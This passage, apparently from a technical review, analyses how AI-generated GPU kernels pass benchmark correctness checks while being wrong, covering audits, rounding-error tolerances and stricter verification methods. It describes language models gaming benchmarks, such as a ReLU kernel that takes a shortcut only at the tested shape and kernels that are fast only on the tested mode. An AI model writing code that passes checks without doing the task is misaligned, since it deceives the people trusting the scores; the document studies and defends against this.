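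In another case, keeping whatever scored well was enough to produce such a kernel, and no knowledge of the test was needed. Opus 4.7's rewrite of one routine made the tested mode 2.10 times as fast and the held-out mode three times slower. The kernel has no branch that singles out the tested mode, and the model's reasoning never mentions the held-out mode in ten rounds.

Gallego also proves a limit on how far anyone can trust a score after a search has used it. Suppose that scores have a range of B, the test uses N randomly drawn configurations, and the search receives k bits of feedback. With probability 1 − β, the true score is no more than r below the measured one, where

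r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

Suppose a search runs for ten rounds, each revealing only whether the new kernel is better (k = 10), and tests kernels on three configurations. At 95% confidence, r is 1.33B, which is more than the whole range, so the score provides no guarantee. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. Benchmark designers choose configurations by hand rather than at random, so the exact numbers don't carry over. But the bound holds for any method of proposing kernels, regardless of intent.

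The experiments used one chip and mostly one search per model and task. When Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's searches, one loss of speed recurred through different specialised code, one harmless case recurred, and one of the original gains did not appear. The 30% figure could therefore be quite different in another run.

### What code can show about intent

Among the kernels that give wrong answers, GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel is the clearest sign that a model knew about the test. It takes its shortcut only at the benchmark's exact shape. The model had written a correct version for other shapes, and such a branch is very unlikely to be an accident. The softmax kernel that worked on chunks of 1,024 elements looks more like a mistake, because it has no branch for the test and it is easy to confuse a chunk with a whole row when dividing a row among threads.

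A kernel's source code can show which conditions it checks and whether it bypasses a correct version of itself, but not why the model wrote it that way. The KernelBench prompt makes the reason harder to judge because it includes the function that generates the test inputs. That function shows that every input to the ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and for those inputs, returning them unchanged is correct. A model might treat the generator as part of the specification, much as a programmer uses the fact that a matrix is diagonal. The ReLU kernel therefore shows that the model used information about the test, but not that it understood this to be cheating.

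A model's written reasoning helps a little in judging whether it is gaming the benchmark deliberately. Opus 4.7 openly described its fast branch as the benchmark case, which suggests it was not hiding the branch but fits either gaming or ordinary specialisation. Self-review has given unclear results. In the workshop study, Zhao and colleagues had the agents review their own searches for signs of exploiting the benchmark. The hacking rate was 59.1% with a review after each improvement, against 78.5% without reviews. When agents reviewed their searches after a random 15% of steps, the rate was 61.5%, but at 10% and 20% it was about 80%. There is no obvious reason for reviews to work at 15% but not at 10% or 20%, so some of the apparent benefit may be noise.

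A better test of whether a shortcut depends on the prompt is to change the prompt and see whether the shortcut disappears, as Gallego did. Zhang and colleagues ran a weaker test of the same kind when they hid the inputs and requested second attempts.

Hiding the input generator would not stop reinforcement learning from finding the same shortcuts. The example prompt that Baronio and colleagues print contains the reference class but no input generator. A model trained this way could still stumble on a ReLU kernel that doesn't handle negative numbers, and if the harness tested only positive ones, every such kernel would earn full reward. Hiding the generator removes information that a model could use deliberately, but the shortcut would still earn reward until the test included inputs on which it fails.

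## How many accepted kernels are wrong?

The original checks can't identify the wrong kernels they accepted, so researchers have retested accepted kernels with stricter checks. Reported failure rates range from 20% to nearly 70%, largely because the audits define "wrong" differently.

### Errors planted on purpose

*The Correctness Illusion* starts from a collection of 24 kernels that Sarkar built so that the wrong ones would be known in advance. Fifteen are correct, and nine contain a planted mistake of a kind that language models make when they write kernels. One GELU kernel leaves out a factor of 0.5. Two normalisation kernels omit a square root. A matrix-multiplication kernel overwrites its running total at each step instead of adding to it. A LeakyReLU kernel multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of 0.01.

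Sarkar retested each kernel on 30 inputs of varying shape in each of two number formats, comparing the outputs with a reference computed in fp64, a 64-bit format with about 16 decimal digits of precision. The retest rejected all 9 faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty version of FlashAttention and repeated the experiment on five types of NVIDIA GPU. On every type, the retest rejected all 10 faulty kernels and accepted all 16 correct ones.

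The paper also lists the nine original faulty kernels as accepted by the standard check. This is less convincing, because it doesn't state the shape, inputs or tolerance of that check, and KernelBench's own settings would catch some of the mistakes. A GELU kernel without the factor of 0.5 returns twice the right answer, which is far outside the tolerance for most inputs. Other mistakes would pass, such as the LeakyReLU error, which affects only negative inputs and so doesn't show up with inputs between 0 and 1. A missing square root would also pass in KernelBench's L2 normalisation problem at the 0.01 tolerance, because the right and wrong outputs are both smaller than 0.01.

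The experiment is good evidence that testing kernels on varied inputs against a precise reference can separate correct ones from wrong ones. Because Sarkar planted the mistakes, it doesn't measure the error rate of any real system.

### An audit of 2,638 kernels

Shah and Shrestha audited accepted kernels from 8,920 training examples that Liu and colleagues released with Dr. Kernel. The release doesn't record whether each kernel was correct, so Shah and Shrestha treated a recorded speedup as evidence that the kernel had passed.

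They kept 3,134 kernels from seven classes of operation, including matrix products, softmax, normalisation and sums. They then removed 164 with no recorded speedup, 51 that took no floating-point input, and 281 whose failures they blamed on their own compiler or test environment, leaving 2,638. This selection excludes kernels that only process each element separately, such as a plain activation function, so a shortcut like the one in GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel would mostly fall outside the audit.

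Ten of the verifier's twelve checks applied to these kernels. They cover varied values and shapes, different number formats, repeatability, and the handling of NaN and infinity. A kernel counts as defective if it fails at least one, and 1,639 kernels (62.1%) did.

Shah and Shrestha also ran the kernels through a copy of KernelBench's original check, at its tolerance of 0.01. The table compares the verdicts.

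| | Passed the audit | Failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench's check accepted | 985 | 1,487 |
| KernelBench's check rejected | 14 | 152 |

Of the 2,472 kernels that KernelBench's check accepted, 60% failed the audit. The bottom row shows that another 166 kernels had a recorded speedup but failed KernelBench's loose check, so a recorded speedup doesn't guarantee acceptance. The original system may have checked these kernels differently, or they may behave differently on the newer GPU that Shah and Shrestha used.

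Making KernelBench's fp32 tolerance a hundred times smaller, at its newer value of 0.0001, removes only 15% of the 1,487 disputed kernels. The check then accepts 84.6% of the kernels, and 1,263 of those fail the audit. By subtraction, the tighter tolerance also rejects only about 16 more of the kernels that passed the audit. Most of the disputed kernels fail on inputs or behaviour that KernelBench's check never tests, whatever its tolerance.

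### Is the audit just stricter?

The disagreement between Shah and Shrestha's audit and the looser check is lopsided, with 1,487 kernels one way and 14 the other, but an unreasonably strict audit would produce such a split as well as a reasonable one. Shah and Shrestha cite the split as part of their answer to the objection that no ordinary kernel could meet their standard, arguing that a merely stricter check would disagree in both directions. However, a check that is stricter in every respect rejects everything the looser one rejects and more, so all of the disagreement would go one way.

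Their four main defences are stronger, though each covers only part of the objection. The first is a positive control, in which they ran seven of their own separately verified kernels through the same checks. All seven passed every check that applied to them. However, six had already helped to set the audit's tolerances, so only one tests those tolerances independently. The check on new shapes also applied to only one of the seven, so the control provides little evidence about whether the 420 shape failures are fair.

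As a second defence, Shah and Shrestha tested the tolerances directly by adding errors of known size to correct results and finding the point at which each check began to reject them. For the main check on output values, this limit was 147 times the rounding error of a correct kernel and 1/57 of the error of a wrong one. Ordinary rounding is therefore unlikely to explain many of the failures. It may explain some in kernels that use TF32 for matrix products, but leaving out the whole matrix-product class barely changes the overall failure rate, to 61.9%.

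For the third, they compared their copy of KernelBench's check with the original code on 1,030 kernels, and the two agreed on 98.5%. This shows that they reproduced the standard check faithfully, but not that their own checks are fair. The original code and the copy both rejected 171 of these kernels, or 17%, which is close to the rejection rate at the tighter tolerance and far from the 6% at the looser, original one. The comparison therefore probably used the tighter tolerance, although the figure of 1,487 comes from the looser one.

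The most informative defence of the audit is Shah and Shrestha's manual review of 31 kernels that the standard check had accepted and the audit had rejected. They judged 16 to be broken outright and 8 to be wrong only under a tighter tolerance, and dismissed the other 7 as outside the audit's scope. They chose the 31 to represent every kind of failure, so these proportions don't generalise to all 1,487. They also knew that the audit had rejected every kernel, which makes this weaker evidence than a blind review.

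The result doesn't depend on one version of PyTorch. When Shah and Shrestha audited a sample again with an older version, 68.6% of 245 kernels failed.

### Kernels that hide a NaN

Shah and Shrestha give the most weight to a narrower figure, reporting that 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%, failed in a way that would be wrong at any tolerance. The table shows how these kernels failed, with 54 of them counted both in the first row and in one of the others.

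| Failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Returns ordinary numbers where the reference returns NaN or infinity | 868 |
| Output differs between identical runs | 126 |
| Fails to run | 62 |
| Reuses memory that holds an earlier output | 25 |
| Causes a GPU error during testing | 16 |

For the test behind the first row, the verifier places NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input. The kernel's output must have NaNs and infinities in the same places as the reference's output. Without this test, the 39.5% drops to 8.7%, and the share of kernels with any defect drops from 62.1% to 42.9%.

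How serious a hidden NaN is depends on what the kernel is used for. In training, a NaN is often the first sign that something has gone wrong. When Shah and Shrestha trained a model with their own kernels, a quantity that should have shrunk at each step grew instead, and a NaN appeared near step 250, which led them to the bug. A kernel that replaced the NaN with an ordinary number would have let training continue on corrupted values. In a deployed model, NaNs should be rare, and a kernel that hides them can still be correct for every finite input.

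Even without taking a shortcut, a kernel that finds the largest number in a row can hide a NaN by accident. CUDA's ordinary maximum function ignores a NaN when its other argument is a number, whereas PyTorch's max returns the NaN. This may help explain why reductions (sums, means, maxima and the like) had the highest failure rate of the table's categories, at 59.1%, against 25% to 35% for the others. Shah and Shrestha concede that a kernel's author may never have meant it to handle such inputs, but argue that a drop-in replacement should behave as the original does. That standard is fair, but it has little to do with reward hacking.

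The remaining 8.7% isn't a firm minimum either. The repeatability check requires the output to match byte for byte over five runs. A kernel whose threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish can fail this check through rounding differences that almost any tolerance would allow. Shah and Shrestha note that some of the 62 kernels that failed to run probably hit compiler problems that the earlier filter missed. A kernel that won't run also can't silently give a wrong answer. Without those two groups and the hidden NaNs, 41 kernels (1.6%) remain. Many more gave wrong finite values, but deciding which of those count requires a tolerance.

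### Other collections

The same verifier gave a milder result on CUDA kernels from Sakana AI's archive. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 kernels that the archive marks as correct. Every one failed at least one check, mostly because the kernels handle only fp32 and the audit also tests 16-bit formats. Shah and Shrestha set those failures aside because the kernels were designed for fp32. That left 43 kernels (20.2%) with some other fault.

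Thirty-seven of the 43 failed at a new shape. Nine differed from the reference in whether they rounded extremely small numbers to zero. Many production kernels do this rounding on purpose, so Shah and Shrestha had left such differences out of the 39.5%. At most five kernels failed in any other way, and the breakdown lists none that hid a NaN. The sample consists of the first suitable entries in the single-operation part of the archive rather than a random selection, so it may cover only a few operations if the archive is sorted by task.

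A larger comparison, *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), assessed six existing checkers on 716 kernels from seven collections. Depending on the checker, between 51.7% and 66.9% of the accepted kernels failed the audit. This range includes the 62.1% but does not confirm it, because kernels could fail for calling a forbidden library or distorting the timing measurement as well as for giving wrong output, and some of the 716 were controls that the researchers had constructed themselves.

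These percentages exclude kernels on which the audit reached no verdict, which probably raises them, because one proven violation is enough to fail a kernel, while a pass requires every check to reach a result. The audit is more lenient than Shah and Shrestha's in one respect. It leaves the output comparison undecided wherever the reference returns a NaN or an infinity, so it can't count hidden NaNs. The similarity between its figures and the 62.1% is therefore largely a coincidence.

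Li and colleagues also used each checker to select kernels for a fixed set of 232 tasks, which is closer to how people use a checker. The six existing checkers delivered kernels for 40.1% to 90.5% of the tasks, and 15.1% to 40.5% of the delivered kernels were unsafe by the study's labels. Selection based on the audit delivered kernels for only 62 tasks. Of these, 60 were clean, one was unsafe and one had not been reviewed.

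Existing checkers also reject correct kernels. Of 172 kernels that passed the audit, each checker rejected between 9 and 21, a false-reject rate of 5.2% to 12.2%. Human reviewers who didn't know the audit's verdicts largely agreed with them on a sample of 120 kernels. This blind review is a better safeguard than Shah and Shrestha's review of their own rejections.

Audits can be wrong as well. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement errors in 19 of their own experiments, and each had produced a confident but false conclusion before they noticed it. One run marked every kernel as cheating when it had not tested any. In another, a missing random seed gave the kernel different weights from the reference. A third calculated relative errors on outputs close to zero, which made three correct convolution kernels seem wrong by a factor of 100 billion. Two of the ten errors hid real speedups.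 Running a known-correct kernel through the whole process exposed four of the ten, so a positive control like Shah and Shrestha's is worth having but can easily miss a fault in the audit.

### Defective, wrong in use, or faster because wrong

People who quote these audits often confuse three rates: the share of accepted kernels with any defect, the share that give wrong answers on inputs a user might plausibly supply, and the share that are faster because they are wrong. The 62.1% is an estimate of the share with any defect. It is a good reason to test an accepted kernel further before using it in a PyTorch program. But a kernel that hides a NaN counts the same toward that figure as one that gets ordinary arithmetic wrong.

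None of these audits measures how many kernels are wrong on plausible inputs. The 23.6% failure rate that Shah and Shrestha found with varied values may include many kernels that fail only on extreme values. KernelBench's own check uses more ordinary inputs, so its results are a rough guide. It rejected 6.3% of the 2,638 kernels at the original tolerance and 15.4% at the tighter one.

Even that guide could be too high, because some of the kernels rejected at the tighter tolerance may compute the right function with less precise arithmetic. It could also be too low, because the check uses one shape per task and can miss padding errors. The rate also varies a great deal between collections, and only one of the 213 Sakana kernels gave wrong values. The 14% that Zhang and colleagues found is a share of problems, so it doesn't help estimate the share of accepted kernels that are wrong.

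The third rate matters most for reward hacking, and it appears to be much lower. In one clear case from Shah and Shrestha's audit, a matrix-multiplication kernel returns the same block of memory on every call, so each new result overwrites the previous one. They attribute its recorded 4.04× speedup to this defect. Only 25 of the 2,638 kernels, just under 1%, reused memory in this way. Most of the other defects, such as hiding a NaN or failing at an untested shape, don't necessarily save time, so they are poor evidence that a kernel gained speed by being wrong.

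Zhang and colleagues looked for hacks among the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the extended tests and confirmed six, or 1.3%. That count leaves out kernels the tests had already removed, such as the ReLU kernel. It includes kernels whose speed came mainly from something other than the hack, such as the hinge-loss kernel.

The failure rates in the Amazon team's search (1.8%) and Gallego's experiments (two kernels in 53) are similarly low, even though both selected kernels for speed. Both figures may include kernels whose mistakes didn't make them faster, so neither shows how many kernels were faster because they were wrong.

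## How tight should the tolerance be, and when is lower precision cheating?

The simplest way to reject more wrong kernels is to allow smaller errors, which works for kernels that are slightly inaccurate everywhere. Most of the disputed kernels in Shah and Shrestha's audit still passed under a tighter tolerance, because they fail on inputs or behaviour that the standard check never tests. A tolerance that is too tight would also reject correct kernels, because they have rounding errors too.

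### The rounding error of a long sum

Suppose a kernel adds N numbers one at a time in fp32. After each addition the hardware rounds the running total to the nearest number it can store. Neighbouring fp32 numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart, and rounding moves a result by at most half that gap, so one addition introduces a relative error of at most

ε = 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006

If every rounding went the same way, the errors would add up to N × ε times the size of the running total. In practice about half go up and half go down, so most of the error cancels. The sum of N independent errors with random signs grows in proportion to √N, just as someone who takes N steps at random, forwards or backwards, typically ends up about √N steps from the start. The expected error is therefore roughly

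error ≈ ε × √N × scale

where scale is the typical size of the running total. For a scale of 1:

| Number of terms | Error if all roundings go the same way (ε × N) | Expected error (ε × √N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.0000019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |

Measurements in *MKEvolve* fit this growth well. The outputs of a product of two N × N matrices of standard normal numbers themselves grow as √N, so the error should grow in proportion to N. The average fp32 error rose from 0.0000036 at N = 256 to 0.000054 at N = 4,096, a 15-fold increase for sums 16 times as long. The formula's values are about four times too high because most roundings move the total by less than half a gap and the total is small at the start of the sum.

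The formula overestimates the error even more when a kernel splits the sum among threads. If 1,000 threads each add 1,000 of a million numbers, and the kernel then adds the 1,000 partial totals, no number goes through more than about 2,000 roundings, so the estimate falls from 0.00006 to about 0.000003.

Zhang and colleagues use the √N formula to justify their fp32 tolerance of 0.001, but they give 2⁻²⁴ as 0.000000119, which is the value of 2⁻²³. This doubles their error estimate for a million terms, to 0.00012. The mistake matters because 0.00012 is just above KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001, while the correct estimate, 0.00006, is below it. They then raise their estimate about fivefold, to 0.0006, to allow for several sums in a row and for functions such as exponentials. The corrected figure would be 0.0003, so a tolerance of 0.0001 could still reject some correct kernels, but the paper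 doesn't derive the factor of five. The error of up to 0.001 measured in correct convolution kernels is stronger evidence that 0.0001 is too strict for some tasks.

### What a tenfold tighter tolerance changed

Zhang and colleagues scored their seven language models at both tolerances. The effect was largest on KernelBench's level 1, the single operations:

| Language model | Solved at 0.001 | Solved at 0.0001 | Average speedup at 0.001 | Average speedup at 0.0001 |
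|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90× | 1.25× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85× | 0.85× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% | 0.29× | 0.57× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% | 0.55× | 0.58× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32× | 0.64× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46× | 0.85× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% | 0.58× | 0.70× |

GPT-5.5's average speedup rose because slow kernels failed the stricter check, not because its kernels got faster. The paper averages speedups only over the problems that a language model solved, so failed kernels drop out of the average. Working back from the two averages, GPT-5.5's kernels for the 16 problems it lost must have run, on average, at no more than about 0.16 times PyTorch's speed. Kernels that slow are unlikely to be reward hacks, so the tighter tolerance mostly removed kernels whose errors gave them no speed advantage.

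Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost problems to long sums, as in layer normalisation, batch normalisation and softmax, whose rounding errors approach 0.0001 even when the kernel is correct. This can't explain KernelBench's softmax problem, where an output of all zeros passes at a tolerance of 0.0001. Convolutions seem a likelier cause. They also contain long sums, and their measured errors in *MKEvolve*'s tests are about a thousand times those of layer normalisation. A language model's handwritten convolution can also easily be much slower than the library's. The paper also assumes the rejected kernels were correct and doesn't test them separately.

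The choice of tolerance affects the paper's main findings. At 0.001, GPT-5.5 solves 16 more single-operation problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at 0.0001 they tie. At 0.001, no language model beats PyTorch on average at any level, but at 0.0001 GPT-5.5 beats it on single operations. These averages cover different sets of problems, so they are a poor basis for either comparison. KernelBench's fast_p score avoids this flaw because it divides by the total number of tasks, so rejecting a kernel can only lower the score.

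### Deriving a tolerance or measuring one

Shah and Shrestha turn the formula into a tolerance. To test whether a kernel's sums are accurate, they allow an error of about

4 × ε × √N × scale

With a scale of 1, this tolerance is 0.0000075 for a thousand terms and 0.00024 for a million. KernelBench's fixed tolerance of 0.0001 is 13 times the first value and less than half the second, so it is too loose for short sums and too strict for very long ones. When Shah and Shrestha tried this check on an operation with a known answer, the correct kernel's error was 110 times smaller than the tolerance, and the smallest error they counted as real was 76 times larger than the tolerance.

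A derived tolerance works for an operation that nobody has tested before, but someone has to work out how many terms go into each output and how large the running total gets, and extend the formula to operations that do more than add. The tolerance can also be close to the size of the errors it is meant to catch. Another of Shah and Shrestha's checks uses an input designed to expose a bad order of addition, and its tolerance of 0.001 is only 1.2 times smaller than the smallest real error.

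The alternative is to set the tolerance from the measured error of correct kernels. According to Sarkar's *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), hand-picked tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times that error. Sarkar instead calibrates a tolerance for each combination of operation and number format by running a correct kernel many times, taking the error that 95% of the runs stay below, and multiplying it by 1.5.

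In the results Shah and Shrestha summarise, the calibrated tolerances raised detection of planted bugs from 1,805 to 2,034 of 2,467 runs (73.2% to 82.4%). They also raised false rejects from 0 to 20 of 1,882 runs of correct kernels (1.1%). At that rate, a harness that tests each kernel on five inputs and fails it on any mismatch would reject about 5% of correct kernels. Most of Sarkar's false rejects were on normalisation, softmax and sigmoid kernels, whose usual error is so small that a few unlucky runs exceed even the enlarged limit.

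Calibration still missed 433 of the faulty runs, and it requires a kernel that somebody already trusts. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a trusted kernel in *SOL-ExecBench*, the paper on NVIDIA's benchmark of that name, by calibrating on the reference itself. For fp32 and bf16 problems, they run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance its outputs need, and add 25%. Each problem is tested at several tensor sizes, and each test gets its own limits. But these limits reflect how one implementation behaves, and a correct kernel that adds its numbers in a different order may need more than the extra 25%.

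### Checking each step

A kernel that performs several operations is also harder to check, because later steps can hide an earlier error. *MKEvolve* demonstrates this on a Transformer's attention layer and feed-forward block. The feed-forward block normalises its input, multiplies it by a matrix, applies GELU, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the original input back. The researchers planted five faults in the attention layer and six in the feed-forward block, then ran every version 20 times.

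With bf16 arithmetic, no fixed tolerance on the final output worked well. For the feed-forward block, an absolute tolerance of 0.01 rejected the correct version in all 20 runs. A tolerance of 0.1 accepted it every time, but also accepted two of the faulty versions every time and another in most runs. The attention layer passed at 0.01 and failed at 0.001, so two parts of the same network need different limits.

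This casts some doubt on the bf16 results of Zhang and colleagues, who set both atol and rtol to 0.01. On short sequences of operations, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of problems in fp32 but 84.5% in bf16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 94.8% to 38.1%. They attribute the drop to language models' difficulty with low-precision arithmetic, but some of the rejected kernels may have been correct, with ordinary bf16 errors.

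*MKEvolve* addresses this by comparing every intermediate tensor with the reference. Each step gets its own absolute tolerance, set three standard deviations above the largest error in 20 runs of the correct version. Both methods caught six of the eleven faults in every bf16 run. The table shows the other five.

| Planted fault, in bf16 | Runs caught from the final output | Runs caught by checking each step |
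|---|---|---|
| Softmax without subtracting the largest value | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Layer normalisation without subtracting the mean | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sigmoid form of GELU | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| bf16 running total in the attention layer | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| bf16 running total in the feed-forward block | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The sigmoid form of GELU is a well-known approximation that replaces Φ(x), the normal probability in the exact function, with 1/(1 + e^(−1.702x)). It differs from exact GELU by at most about 0.02. After GELU, the second matrix multiplication mixes this error with bf16 rounding errors of similar size. To measure how well an error limit could separate the correct version from the faulty one, the researchers subtracted the correct version's largest error from the faulty version's smallest error. At the final output the difference was −0.0022, so the errors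 overlapped and no single limit could have separated all the runs. Immediately after GELU it was +0.016, a gap wide enough to set a limit that separates them.

The softmax row is less impressive than it looks, because leaving out the step of subtracting the maximum does harm only when the exponentials overflow. The step-by-step check caught small rounding differences in 12 runs, but a single input with large scores would expose the overflow itself.

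Checking each step also has practical drawbacks. A fused kernel keeps its intermediate values in registers and never writes them out, so the harness has nothing to compare. *MKEvolve* builds kernels from separate parts, so the method works between parts but not inside them. In fp32, the method caught only one more of the 220 faulty runs, and it wrongly rejected one of 20 correct runs of the feed-forward block. The researchers used KernelBench's fixed tolerance of 0.0001 for their main results so that others could compare them.

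### A more precise answer, and an error relative to size

A harness that compares two fp32 results measures the rounding errors of both, so a kernel that is more accurate than PyTorch can fail because its result differs from PyTorch's. Sarkar's checker therefore computes the reference in fp64, where ε is 2⁻⁵³ and the expected error for a million terms is about a ten-trillionth of the scale. Any difference that matters then comes from the kernel. The fp64 reference is slower to compute and takes twice the memory of an fp32 one. The tensor in KernelBench's ReLU problem would take up nearly 13 gigabytes in fp64.

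For 16-bit kernels, Shah and Shrestha also round the inputs to the kernel's format before giving them to a reference that computes in fp32. Unlike the DeepGEMM tests, their check therefore doesn't count that rounding as the kernel's error.

Even with a better reference, a correct kernel's error grows with the scale of the values. In *MKEvolve*'s bf16 matrix products, the largest error of a correct kernel was 0.00006 when the entries had a standard deviation of 0.01, and 2,000 when they lay between −100 and 100. Both errors are about 0.4% of the largest expected output, so dividing by the size of the output lets one limit work for both tests. However, errors in small outputs can then go undetected when other outputs are large.

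Of these methods, a derived bound with an fp64 reference seems the best starting point for a benchmark because it doesn't need trusted kernels or access to their intermediate values. But ε in that bound depends on the number format, and developers disagree about which format a kernel may use.

### Computing in fewer bits

In the SOL-ExecBench paper, Lin and colleagues ran an AI system on all 235 of the benchmark's problems and rejected 589 (14.5%) of its submissions. The most common reason was what they call a precision downgrade, which accounted for 259 rejections (6.4% of all submissions). In these, the kernel computes in a lower precision than the problem uses, such as fp16 instead of fp32, and converts the result back. Most of the other rejected submissions tampered with the timing or returned stored results.

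The converted output has the type that the problem asks for, so a check can detect the lower precision only from the values. Rounding a number to fp16 changes it by at most 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.05%. If rounding the final result to fp16 is the kernel's only error, allclose accepts every output at a tolerance of 0.001. At 0.0001, it can reject outputs larger than about 0.5.

A kernel that rounds only its inputs to fp16, and keeps its running total and output in fp32, is much harder to catch. Suppose each output is a sum of 1,000 products and all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the outputs are around 250. The rounding errors in the inputs have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.003 in each output. A tolerance of 0.0001 allows about 0.025, so the kernel passes easily. With standard normal inputs, the products also have random signs and mostly cancel, so the outputs are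 typically around 32. The error is then about 0.009 and the tolerance allows only 0.003, so the kernel fails.

Lin and colleagues list tighter numerical tolerances as their defence against precision downgrades. They also use runtime checks and have a language model read the source code of every submission before it runs. The AI system could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so a conversion to fp16 would usually appear as an explicit instruction in the code. The paper doesn't report how many of the 259 rejections came from the tolerance and how many from the code review, or how often either was mistaken. The 6.4% is therefore the share the evaluation flagged, not a measured rate of wrong kernels.

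The same paper lets a kernel convert to a smaller format if its input and output types match and it meets a tight tolerance, because some fp32 problems don't need all 32 bits. Judging a kernel by its accuracy rather than by whether it converts seems sensible, since a user who gets sufficiently accurate answers loses nothing. But whether a kernel passes then depends on the test inputs. The kernel in the example above passes with positive inputs and fails with normal ones.

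The rule is clearer when the task asks for lower precision. For their bf16 evaluation, Zhang and colleagues told the language models to optimise for bf16 and converted the reference and its inputs to that format. SOL-ExecBench has 33 problems built around 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and a kernel that uses those formats there does what the task asks. The check for such tasks has to be looser, which leaves more room for other errors. For one 8-bit task, *MKEvolve* follows the protocol of another benchmark, FlashInfer-Bench, with an atol of 0.1 and an rtol of 0.2, and requires only 85% of the outputs to pass, so the other 15% can hold any values.

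### TF32 and 16-bit running totals

TF32 is a borderline case because it rounds inputs to 10 mantissa bits, the same number as fp16, yet PyTorch offers it as a standard setting for fp32 work. In the example with 1,000 products, a TF32 kernel would make nearly the same errors as the one with fp16 inputs. An AI-written kernel may use TF32 only because it is the default for Triton's matrix multiplication on supported chips.

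TF32's wider range gives it one advantage over fp16. In *MKEvolve*'s test with entries between −100 and 100, typical outputs are around 100,000, which would overflow fp16 but not TF32.

*MKEvolve* switched TF32 off in both PyTorch and Triton because it changed which kernels passed at a tolerance of 0.0001, whereas Zhang and colleagues switched it on in PyTorch and kept the tolerance at 0.001. Both choices are fair because they let PyTorch and the kernel use the same arithmetic. Timing a TF32 kernel against PyTorch in full fp32 is misleading, even if the kernel itself is acceptable.

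Computing the reference output in TF32 creates a different problem, because an accurate fp32 kernel then differs from the reference by the reference's own error. If Zhang and colleagues kept TF32 on when they computed the expected outputs, as well as when they timed PyTorch, some of the slow kernels that failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 could have been handwritten fp32 matrix products that were more accurate than the expected outputs.

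When a kernel keeps a running total in low precision, the error tends to grow with the number of terms. In fp16, ε is 2⁻¹¹, so the √N formula predicts an error of about 1.5% for 1,000 terms and 2.2% for 2,048. The error can be much larger if all the terms are positive. For example, if a kernel adds 131,072 products of numbers between 0 and 1, one at a time in fp16, the total stops growing at 2,048 or below because each new product is too small to change it. The correct answer is about 32,768, so almost any check would catch this.

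Short sums are harder to judge. One of Shah and Shrestha's checks gives the kernel fp16 inputs and tests whether it keeps its running total in fp32. Of the kernels the check applied to, 352 (13.8%) failed. But the tolerance is 2%, and in their calibration an fp16 total exceeded it only in sums of 2,048 terms or more, so a kernel that keeps fp16 totals can pass if its sums are shorter.

In bf16 tasks, the difference can disappear. Both methods missed *MKEvolve*'s two faults with bf16 running totals in every run, because their errors overlapped with those of the correct version at every step. In fp32, both methods caught the same faults every time. A bf16 kernel is hard to call wrong when its output is as accurate as a correct kernel's, but it may be that accurate only at the tested length, as with the Amazon team's fp16 attention kernel. Benchmark designers who want fp32 totals have to state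 that in the task and include sums long enough to show the difference.

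## Which stricter checks would catch these kernels?

No single check catches all the wrong kernels in the earlier sections. The checks that take the least work apply stricter tests to an output the harness already has, so they miss any error that the test inputs don't trigger. Checks that take more work run the kernel again on other inputs, have someone read its source code, or require a proof.

### Judging an output on its own scale

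After finding that KernelBench had accepted their two wrong softmax kernels, Agarwal and colleagues retested every kernel that claimed a speedup. Three of their checks need only the kernel's output and the reference's:

- The relative Frobenius error must be below 0.02, and the largest single error must be below 5% of the largest correct output.
- The kernel must fill about as much of the output with nonzero numbers as the reference does.
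- Where the operation has an invariant, the output must satisfy it. Softmax rows must sum to 1, and normalised vectors must have length 1.

The error limit needs to cover both the relative Frobenius error and the largest single error. A softmax kernel that left one row in 4,096 empty would have a relative Frobenius error of only 1/√4096, or 1.6%, but its largest error would be about as big as the largest correct output. Even together, the two limits can miss errors in small outputs. If the inputs are standard normal, a softmax kernel could return zero for the smallest 9% of its outputs and still meet both limits.

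The second check uses the share of nonzero values in the reference output because some correct outputs are about half zeros. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, wrote a kernel that multiplies two upper-triangular matrices and fills only 50.01% of the output. The kernel is correct because the lower triangle of such a product is zero.

The second check misses the chunked softmax kernel because that kernel fills every position, although Agarwal and colleagues write that any one of the three checks catches both softmax kernels. The second check can also miss an unwritten region if the memory there holds leftover numbers. A harness can guard against this by filling free GPU memory with NaNs before running the kernel.

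Checking an invariant catches both kernels, but an invariant rarely determines the whole output. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) lists three more wrong softmax kernels that pass KernelBench's test. One lacks a barrier that makes threads wait for each other, one skips half the output positions, and one stores every value one place too far to the right. In the last kernel's output, each row loses one value and gains at most one from its neighbour, so its sum stays within 0.000004 of 1. The relative Frobenius error is still about 39%, because neighbouring values are unrelated.

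An agent that knew about the row-sum check could also satisfy it without reading the input, by writing 1/393,216 everywhere. That output passes allclose and fills every position, but its relative Frobenius error is 28%. The error limit is therefore the most useful of the three checks.

None of them catches the GELU polynomial on inputs between 0 and 1, where its relative Frobenius error is 0.6% and its largest error is about 1% of the largest output. Checking the invariant GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x doesn't help either, because the polynomial also satisfies it for every x. Its terms other than x/2 have the same value at x and −x, so they cancel. The ReLU kernel that returns its input has no error on positive inputs, and the hinge-loss kernel's error is about 0.001%.

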